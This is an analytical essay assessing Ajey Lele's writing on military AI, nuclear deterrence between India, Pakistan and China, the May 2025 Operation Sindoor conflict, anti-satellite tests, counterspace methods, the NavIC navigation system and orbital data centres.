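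The answer's main omission is China's own fear of AI. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset the strategic balance without destroying a country's nuclear forces, by making its ability to retaliate less credible. They wrote that American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers worried both China and Russia. They also thought better reconnaissance could help by giving leaders more credible information about a rival whose intentions they could not otherwise guess. An Indian reader would learn from this that the PLA, like India, is partly reacting to a threat.

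### Pakistan and Operation Sindoor

Lele wrote about the May 2025 conflict before it ended. According to MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele’s Opinion Piece ‘Operation Sindoor’* (2025), a notice dated 9 May, he saw India's use of precise, long-range and autonomous systems as a significant shift towards network-centric warfare, in which data links join sensors, weapons and commanders. He expected India's "other advisory", evidently a misprint for "adversary", to take note of the technological superiority Indian forces had shown. He presumably meant China, since the operation was against Pakistan.

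This is Lele's usual argument that superiority deters, applied here to China, which was not fighting. He made it too early, before the ceasefire on 10 May and before India's chief of defence staff acknowledged at the end of the month that India had lost fighter aircraft on the first day. Pakistan flew Chinese-built fighters with Chinese missiles, so China could have seen the conflict as a success for its own weapons.

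India did use AI in the operation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a May 2026 paper from CAPSS, a New Delhi think tank on air power, retired air vice marshal Prashant Mohan calls it the first time India officially acknowledged using AI for targeting. Joshi, who writes for the Observer Research Foundation, another Indian think tank, mentions tools for collating electronic intelligence and forecasting the weather, and software that combined reports into one picture for commanders. These uses are closer to what Lele calls algorithmic warfare than to LAWS as he defines them.

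The word "autonomous" can mislead here. PIB, the Indian government's press office, says that the Akash air defence missile can engage several targets in "Group Mode or Autonomous Mode". In this case, autonomous means that a battery works independently of the group's control centre, not that the missile chooses its targets without human input.

Pakistan also took note, though its work on military AI had begun earlier. Its air force already had an AI centre, and in February 2026 it held the Golden Eagle exercise, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions. Mohan writes that Pakistan appeared to receive AI-backed targeting support during the May conflict, and that India now faces a "two-front AI challenge". *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (2025), by Mirza and Mujahid in a Pakistani journal, argues that India leads the race and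 forces Pakistan to follow. So far, India's display of its technology seems to have prompted more imitation than restraint.

### India's investment and its institutions

In his October 2025 commentary "Algorithmic Warfare", Lele argues that India should invest robustly in military AI, develop its own technology and support research. AI can combine data from satellites, drones, sensors and computer networks, giving commanders a clearer picture and letting them decide faster. He calls the advantages "immense and undeniable". He mentions "unintended escalation" only once, in a list of problems that also includes biased algorithms and manipulation by an enemy. He gives no budget and does not rank the projects that need money.

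India created its main military AI institutions in February 2019, after a task force reported in 2018. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which sets strategy, and the Defence AI Project Agency helps the army, navy and air force carry it out. At a symposium in 2022 the government presented 75 AI-enabled defence products.

Lele does not appear to have assessed either body or how India funds military AI research. He sat on a panel about defence AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Samvada World's *AI as India’s Next Force Multiplier* reports that the panel wanted reliable data, common standards across the three services and human oversight of critical decisions, but it attributes none of these views to Lele.

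Other Indian writers have found gaps in India's approach to military AI. *Thinking faster in future wars* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, argues that the greatest problem is institutional. India has the council and the agency but no clear defence AI doctrine, so each part of the armed forces may take its own approach. Gowri (2026), in a paper for CAPSS, calls for comprehensive rules on the use of AI in defence operations. Lele stressed doctrine in his 2019 book but does not return to it in "Algorithmic Warfare". A published doctrine would also help stability, because Pakistan has few other ways to learn what India's systems are allowed to do without human approval.

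### A crisis over mobile missiles

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, treat three risks separately: AI in nuclear command, threats to a country's ability to retaliate, and AI-enabled conventional weapons. These risks could combine in a crisis. Suppose India and Pakistan have exchanged air strikes for two days after an attack in Kashmir, and Pakistan moves its mobile nuclear launchers out of their bases to protect them. The sequence below joins mechanisms that several analysts describe, though Lele has not described such a crisis.

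Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), writes that pattern-recognition software can help satellites and drones track mobile forces. Even if India were looking only for conventional missiles, Pakistan could not be sure of that, because the same search could find nuclear ones.

Khan says that commanders in a fast exchange might have only seconds to verify a threat, and that a misread radar echo, a faked signal or a swarm of drones could give them a false picture. They may also trust the machine too readily, which is known as automation bias. Indian writers share these worries. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control Systems*, from the Indian military institution USI, lists automation bias and errors in algorithms' logic among the dangers. Patil warns of false alarms about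 attacks in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*.

In March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, but it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, which shows how little time there already is to react. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the error two days later. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time. During an exchange of strikes, Pakistani officers would have had much less reason to assume an accident.

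Next, Pakistan's leaders begin to fear that they will lose their deterrent. Khan calls this "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure, and notes that AI can cause it even when it has no role in nuclear command, by changing what leaders believe will survive. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, puts the threat to a country's second strike first among four ways military AI could undermine deterrence. Chen and Zhu reached a similar conclusion about China and the United States, and expected decision makers to face more pressure to strike first.

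Pakistan might respond by scattering its launchers more widely or by letting field commanders fire if they lose contact with headquarters. Indian software could detect the movement and report it as preparation for an attack. Pakistan would then have to convince India that it was only protecting its weapons. Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, a notice for a Harvard seminar that imagines a replay of the May 2025 crisis, says that AI supplies plenty of information but too little confidence that a rival's intentions are peaceful.

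The sequence depends on how well AI can find launchers, and there are good reasons for doubt. In 1991 American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a US Air Force study could not confirm afterwards that they had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, and Saalman cites a Chinese satellite that used AI to identify small objects with 95 per cent precision. In the technical sense, this means that 95 of every 100 objects the software reports are real. It does not measure how many objects the software missed, which an attacker most needs to know.

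Even with a very good system, attacking Pakistan's launchers would be a bad gamble for India. If Pakistan had 50 launchers, and India found each one with a probability of 90 per cent and destroyed 90 per cent of those it found, each launcher would have a 19 per cent chance of surviving. India should then expect nine or ten to be left. If the launchers' fates were independent, the chance that none survived would be 0.81 to the power of 50, or less than one in 30,000. They may not be independent, however, because software that learns to see through one launcher's camouflage may see through all of them. That would make both total success and total failure more likely.

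Pakistan's commanders would not know India's true figures and might assume the worst. The danger therefore comes more from Pakistan's fear of a disarming strike than from India's ability to carry one out. Chen and Zhu suggest that a threatened country can attack the enemy's sensors, fool its software or use decoys. They admit that such measures could also deepen mistrust and lead to accidental escalation.

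### Deterrence and escalation

Lele mostly considers the period before a conflict, when a display of technology may persuade a rival not to start one. One can infer from his general argument that India's ability to find launchers would make Pakistan more cautious. Khan, Sethi, and Mirza and Mujahid are more concerned with the arms race that such a display encourages and with what happens once shooting begins. Both effects are possible in the same rivalry, but the evidence from 2025 does not favour Lele's view. India's technological lead did not prevent the massacre of tourists at Pahalgam in April, for which India blamed Pakistan, or deter Pakistan from retaliating after India's first strikes in May.

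The effects also differ between the two rivalries. India and China both promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so fear of losing its launchers should not lead either country to fire early. India would more likely respond to better Chinese surveillance by building more missiles and submarines. Pakistan makes no such promise, and many Pakistanis doubt India's. In 2019 Rajnath Singh, the minister whose speech opens "Algorithmic Warfare", said that India's future policy on first use would depend on circumstances.

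When India arms against one rival, it can also alarm the other. The Diplomat's *South Asia's Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* (2023) quotes General Bipin Rawat, then India's army chief, who in 2019 pointed to China's spending on AI and said, "We cannot be left behind." A system that India buys to keep up with China can also search for Pakistani launchers. Lele discusses China and Pakistan separately and misses this link.

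Lele and Khan also disagree about speed. In the 2019 article, Lele argues that missile defence works only if it is fully autonomous, because a ballistic missile leaves people so little time. Khan wants automated air defences to "pause and verify", with a second confirmation before they attack a wider set of targets during an unclear alert. The two positions are compatible if armed forces treat interception and retaliation differently. Shooting down an incoming missile over one's own territory usually does little harm if the alarm is false, and may spare leaders a hurried decision. Aircraft are an exception because they may have people on board. A retaliatory strike can wait for a person to check the alarm.

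India has said almost nothing official about AI and nuclear weapons. According to Saalman, a 2022 defence ministry report on military uses of AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the UN have refused to discuss the connection. Under a structure India published in 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Prakash Menon, a retired Indian general, urged the government in 2023 to declare that AI would never launch them on its own. Karnad (2023), in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, called the proposal foolish and dangerous, partly because AI was still at a formative stage. The early stage of the technology is a reason to keep AI available for maintenance or intelligence analysis, but a poor reason to keep open the option of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself.

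A declaration of that kind would not reassure Pakistan about its launchers, since the threat to them comes from surveillance and conventional missiles. Khan therefore also proposes a hotline for incidents involving drones and an informal understanding that neither side will launch cyberattacks on systems close to nuclear command. Lele has not proposed anything comparable for India and Pakistan. The closest he comes is in his March 2026 article for The Wire, where he warns armed forces against relying too heavily on untested AI, but he was writing about the American and Israeli campaign in Iran.

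## Space systems, counterspace weapons and AI

Software that searches for a missile launcher needs recent images of the ground, a drone sent to attack the launcher needs position data, and commanders need a link to both. Satellites supply much of this, so an armed force that loses them also loses much of what its AI can do, however good the software is. Aircraft and ground radars can fill some of the gaps, but they cover less of an enemy's territory.

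In his 2019 article on autonomous weapons, Lele uses the THAAD missile defence system as an example. Before THAAD can fire, an infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile launch and sends a warning through a communications satellite. Radar then tracks the missile, and the system selects which battery should intercept it. Lele calls the whole process autonomous, but it would start later without the satellites.

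Lele seldom connects AI and space directly. In *Cyber Threats to Space Domain* (2023), he writes that armed forces need satellites for navigation, missile warning, weather forecasts, communications and intelligence. He does not discuss how losing these services would affect military AI, so that connection is an inference from his work.

### The Asian space competition

In *Asian Space Race*, Lele (2012) asks whether Asia's space powers are trying to surpass one another or only pursuing their own goals. According to the publisher's description, China, Japan and India have similar social and scientific aims but probably different military ones. The two are hard to tell apart because a satellite that photographs crops can also photograph an airfield. In a later journal article, Lele described a security dilemma in space between India and China, which is closer to a race, at least in military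 systems.

In January 2007, China tested an anti-satellite missile by destroying an old weather satellite about 850 km up. Much of the debris is still in orbit. In *China's Posture in Space and its Implications*, Lele writes that the test raised fears of weapons in space. When a reader later asked whether India should develop a similar weapon, Lele said yes, but advised against copying the Chinese test. He said India could hit a target at 150 to 250 km, where debris falls out of orbit sooner, and could also invest in jamming satellites.

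On 27 March 2019, in a test called Mission Shakti, India used a missile defence interceptor to destroy its own satellite Microsat-R, which it had deliberately placed in an orbit only 282 km high, according to Carnegie Endowment (2019).

Lele defended India's March 2019 anti-satellite test in East Asia Forum's *India makes strides towards space security* (2019). He wrote that India had told China, Russia and the United States well in advance, which suggested that it wanted to be "totally transparent". India had been less open about a failed attempt in February. According to Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, it gave only a vague notice of a missile test, and outside observers recognised the attempt as an anti-satellite test only after the March test succeeded.

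Lele expected most of the debris to burn up within weeks and thought it highly unlikely to endanger the International Space Station. The station came to no harm, but some tracked fragments stayed in orbit for more than two years. Choosing a low target reduces the debris but does not eliminate it, because a collision throws some pieces into higher orbits.

It is less clear that the test deterred anyone. The Space Review's *The implications of India's ASAT test* predicts that the test will be stabilising because it will deter potential adversaries. But Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that, although India had aimed the test squarely at China, it would not stop China from interfering with Indian satellites in a war, since China has several ways to disable them without physically striking them (Shukla 2019, *China can strike India's satellite system despite ASAT test*).

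The interceptor also has limited reach. India's defence scientists are confident it can hit satellites up to 1,000 km away, according to The Space Review. That covers most imaging satellites, but navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 km or higher. India can therefore threaten some of the satellites China would use to find targets, but not BeiDou, the Chinese navigation system that would guide weapons to them.

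Lele (2023), in *Indian ASAT*, still considers Mission Shakti, India's anti-satellite test, a success, writing that it achieved India's political aims of signalling to adversaries and raising its standing in space. The article's full title calls it "a comma, not a full stop", which implies that India should go further. Yet in 2019 he called weaponising space foolish, and Lele (2024), in *Power Politics Transcends Space Security*, wants a verifiable, legally binding agreement on space security. He probably sees no contradiction, because he expected the test to help India contribute to treaties and insisted that any treaty be fair.

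A ban on space weapons would be hard to verify. In his 2023 monograph, Lele accepts that any technology able to damage a satellite could count as a space weapon, which would include many ordinary missiles and radio transmitters. A ban on destructive tests would be much easier to verify because other countries can track the debris.

### Missiles, jamming and cyberattacks

A counterspace capability is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying an opponent's satellites or their links to the ground. Lele divides these capabilities into four types, following a common classification.

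| Method | Effect | Reversible? | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or other collision | Destroys the satellite | No | Hundreds or thousands of pieces |
| Laser, microwave or electromagnetic pulse | Blinds sensors or damages electronics | Sometimes | Usually none |
| Jamming | Drowns out signals to or from the satellite | Yes, when the jammer stops | None |
| Cyberattack | Steals or alters data, interrupts service or takes control | Depends on what the attacker does | None, unless the attacker causes a collision |

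Jamming a satellite's uplink, the signal sent up to it, takes a powerful transmitter and can affect users over a wide area. Jamming the downlink takes much less power, because the satellite's signal is faint by the time it reaches the ground, but it affects only receivers near the jammer. An attacker can also "spoof" a navigation receiver with false signals so that it calculates the wrong position. This could be worse than jamming for an autonomous drone, because a drone that loses its signal can turn back, while one with a false position may attack the wrong place.

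Reversible cyberattacks can still be hard to contain. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems that connected customers to Viasat's KA-SAT satellite but did not harm the satellite itself. Lele reports that the attack affected about 30,000 terminals and disrupted the operation of some 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, and that restoring normal service took more than two weeks. According to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2025), Ukraine replaced the affected systems with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

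Lele also describes a June 2008 intrusion in which hackers completed every step needed to command NASA's Terra satellite but sent no commands. In a crisis, a satellite's owner could not easily tell whether such an intruder was spying or preparing to disable the satellite.

Lele thinks a direct attack on satellites would escalate a conflict unnecessarily, and he calls jamming and cyberattack the "viable (and preferred)" options. Together with his earlier advice, this suggests that India needs a missile mainly for display and should use jammers in a conflict, though he does not say so directly. But he also says that deterrence in space depends on the opponent knowing that a country can respond. A missile test shows this clearly, but a cyber weapon, like targeting software, is hard to display without helping the rival defeat it.

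### NavIC and India's surveillance satellites

India has lost most of its satellite navigation service without any attack on the system. It decided to build the system, now called NavIC, after the United States refused it GPS data on Pakistani positions during the Kargil war of 1999. The design has seven satellites covering India and up to 1,500 km beyond its borders, with an open signal for civilians and a restricted one for strategic users.

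Lele explains in The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) that only three NavIC satellites still worked for navigation by March 2026. A receiver needs four to calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own clock. The latest loss was IRNSS-1F, whose last atomic clock failed that month. Receivers measure distance by timing a signal that travels at the speed of light, so an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance off by 300 metres. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) identifies the three remaining satellites as 1B, 1I and 1J.

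Six of the 11 navigation satellites that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) launched have failed or partly failed. Many of the failures involved Swiss-made atomic clocks. NVS-02, launched in January 2025, never reached its final orbit because a command signal did not reach an engine valve. Lele also faults ISRO for neglecting ground equipment. Some satellites were idle for years because no ground network made their signals available to ordinary users.

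Lele asks whether success at the Moon and Mars encouraged ISRO to pursue human spaceflight, a space station and a mission to Venus before it had secured basic services. He says the United States, China and Russia built reliable navigation, communication and surveillance systems before their more symbolic missions, but this is only partly true. The United States had spy satellites and a simple naval navigation system before it landed people on the Moon in 1969, but GPS was not fully operational until 1995. The Soviet Union put a person in orbit in 1961, two decades before it launched its first GLONASS navigation satellite.

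The failures don't prove Lele's point about priorities either. Cancelling human spaceflight would not have repaired the Swiss clocks, though it might have freed engineers and money for replacements. His case is stronger on military need. Civilians can use GPS, and Lele told ThePrint that India's armed forces also rely on it and on GLONASS. But the American or Russian government could restrict those services in a war, while China gives Pakistan military-grade BeiDou signals.

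The NavIC article mentions drones and precision weapons but not AI. AI can make a weapon less dependent on navigation satellites, for instance by comparing images from a drone's camera with a stored map, but the map is often made from satellite images.

India's supply of those images is also at risk. Lele's *India's SBS-3 Programme* (2025) describes a plan to launch 52 surveillance satellites within five years, nearly half of them from private companies. He expected the constellation to be operational by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year schedule unless he meant the first satellites. India's PSLV rocket failed in May 2025 with a radar satellite on board and again in January 2026 with a military surveillance satellite. Replacing the two satellites could take two or three years, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the rocket failures may also affect the 52-satellite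 plan and NavIC.

### Satellites in the May 2025 conflict

India and Pakistan both used satellites during Operation Sindoor, including some they did not own. Deccan Herald lists Indian imaging, radar and communications satellites as well as NavIC, though it relies partly on an unnamed official. Muhammad Waqas Haider, a former Pakistan Air Force officer, writes in Asia Times that India also bought images from the American company Maxar to assess the damage from its strikes.

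Indian accounts of how well the satellites performed seem to conflict but can both be right. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said that they had all worked "fantastically well", according to News Arena India, while Lele writes that the operation exposed NavIC's limitations. Only four NavIC satellites were fully operational in 2025, the minimum needed to calculate a position, so each could work perfectly while the system had no spare.

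Pakistan apparently had too few satellite images during the conflict, though the two accounts that indicate this are both Indian. Mishra (2025), in *Pak expands satellite network after Sindoor intelligence gaps*, reports that Pakistan's main military imaging satellite took only one clear picture of key Indian air bases before Pakistan's strikes, and that pictures of the results arrived days later, but names no source. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, said Pakistan was still trying to obtain images on about 12 May 2025, two days after the ceasefire.

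China's help to Pakistan is partly established. In May 2026 Chinese state television broadcast accounts by Chinese engineers who had supported Pakistan's air force on site during the conflict. Chauhan considers this routine service for Chinese-built equipment. Whether China also passed on intelligence in real time is still disputed. Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, then India's deputy army chief, said it did, and cited as evidence that Pakistani officers had described the readiness of an Indian weapon during talks. The head of a think tank linked to India's defence ministry said China had also adjusted its satellite coverage of India before the fighting, according to *India Accuses China of Providing Satellite and Air Defense Support to Pakistan* in India's World.

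Chauhan called the claim about live intelligence "speculation", The Wire reports, but he did not rule out Chinese help. Pakistan had detected some Indian missile units moving, but it could have learned this from spies. It had also misplaced an Indian aircraft carrier group by 100 to 200 nautical miles, which would be unlikely if it had good live surveillance at sea. Chauhan spoke shortly before an expected visit by Xi Jinping, while India was trying to improve relations with China, so political caution may have influenced his answer.

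Haider argues that satellites decisively shaped the war, but in his account of the first night he gives more weight to how well Pakistan had connected its radars, early-warning aircraft, data links and missiles, and to its crews' training. Peri (2025), in *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor*, likewise thinks India needs constant surveillance but considers the networking of its weapons and sensors more critical. Satellites were probably necessary to both sides but not decisive.

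The conflict also complicates Lele's case for the 2019 test. If Pakistan uses Chinese satellites, India cannot destroy them without attacking China. Jamming receivers inside Pakistan would avoid that, which supports Lele's earlier advice to invest in jamming. But navigation systems use similar frequencies, so a crude jammer aimed at BeiDou could also disrupt the GPS receivers that Indian forces depend on.

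### AI data centres and weapons in orbit

Lele discusses AI and space together most fully in *Space-Based Data Centres*, published in The Wire in February 2026. Data centres already use about 1.5 per cent of the world's power, and many need large amounts of fresh water for cooling. Linked satellites in a suitable orbit could draw solar power almost continuously. Lele reports that this could cut carbon emissions by up to a factor of ten. He thinks India should combine data centres on land with some in space, and wants ISRO and private companies to develop a joint programme.

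Lele acknowledges that data centres in space would require much cheaper launches, and that their chips might need replacing every five or six years. He is less critical of the claim that space offers natural cooling, although a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. At 27°C, a square metre of radiator gives off at most about 460 watts from each side, so even a small one-megawatt data centre would need more than 1,000 square metres of radiator. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also lists heat among the main obstacles, along with repairs and the need for stable optical links.

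In the article, Lele notes that the law on data sovereignty in orbit is largely undefined and that ISRO is studying whether to process some satellite data in space. He says almost nothing about military security, but a military use is easy to infer. A surveillance satellite that could recognise a missile launcher by itself would save time by sending down only the launcher's position instead of a large image. This ability would also give an enemy more reason to attack the satellite.

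The 2019 article's short passage on autonomous weapons in orbit is far more speculative. Lele mentions "Rods from God", a Cold War idea for dropping tungsten rods on targets from an orbiting platform. He says such weapons are at the design stage or "in the realm of theoretical possibilities", but that some states could make them operational in the near future. He offers no evidence of a current programme.

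The cost alone makes that unlikely. A tungsten rod six metres long and 30 centimetres thick would weigh about eight tonnes. At the $3,000 per kilogram that Lele gives for a SpaceX launch, putting it in orbit would cost about $24 million, roughly ten times the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile. A platform in low orbit also passes over any one target only briefly, so a state would need many platforms to strike at short notice. If a person chose the target and ordered the release, the rods would also fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons that Lele uses in the same article.
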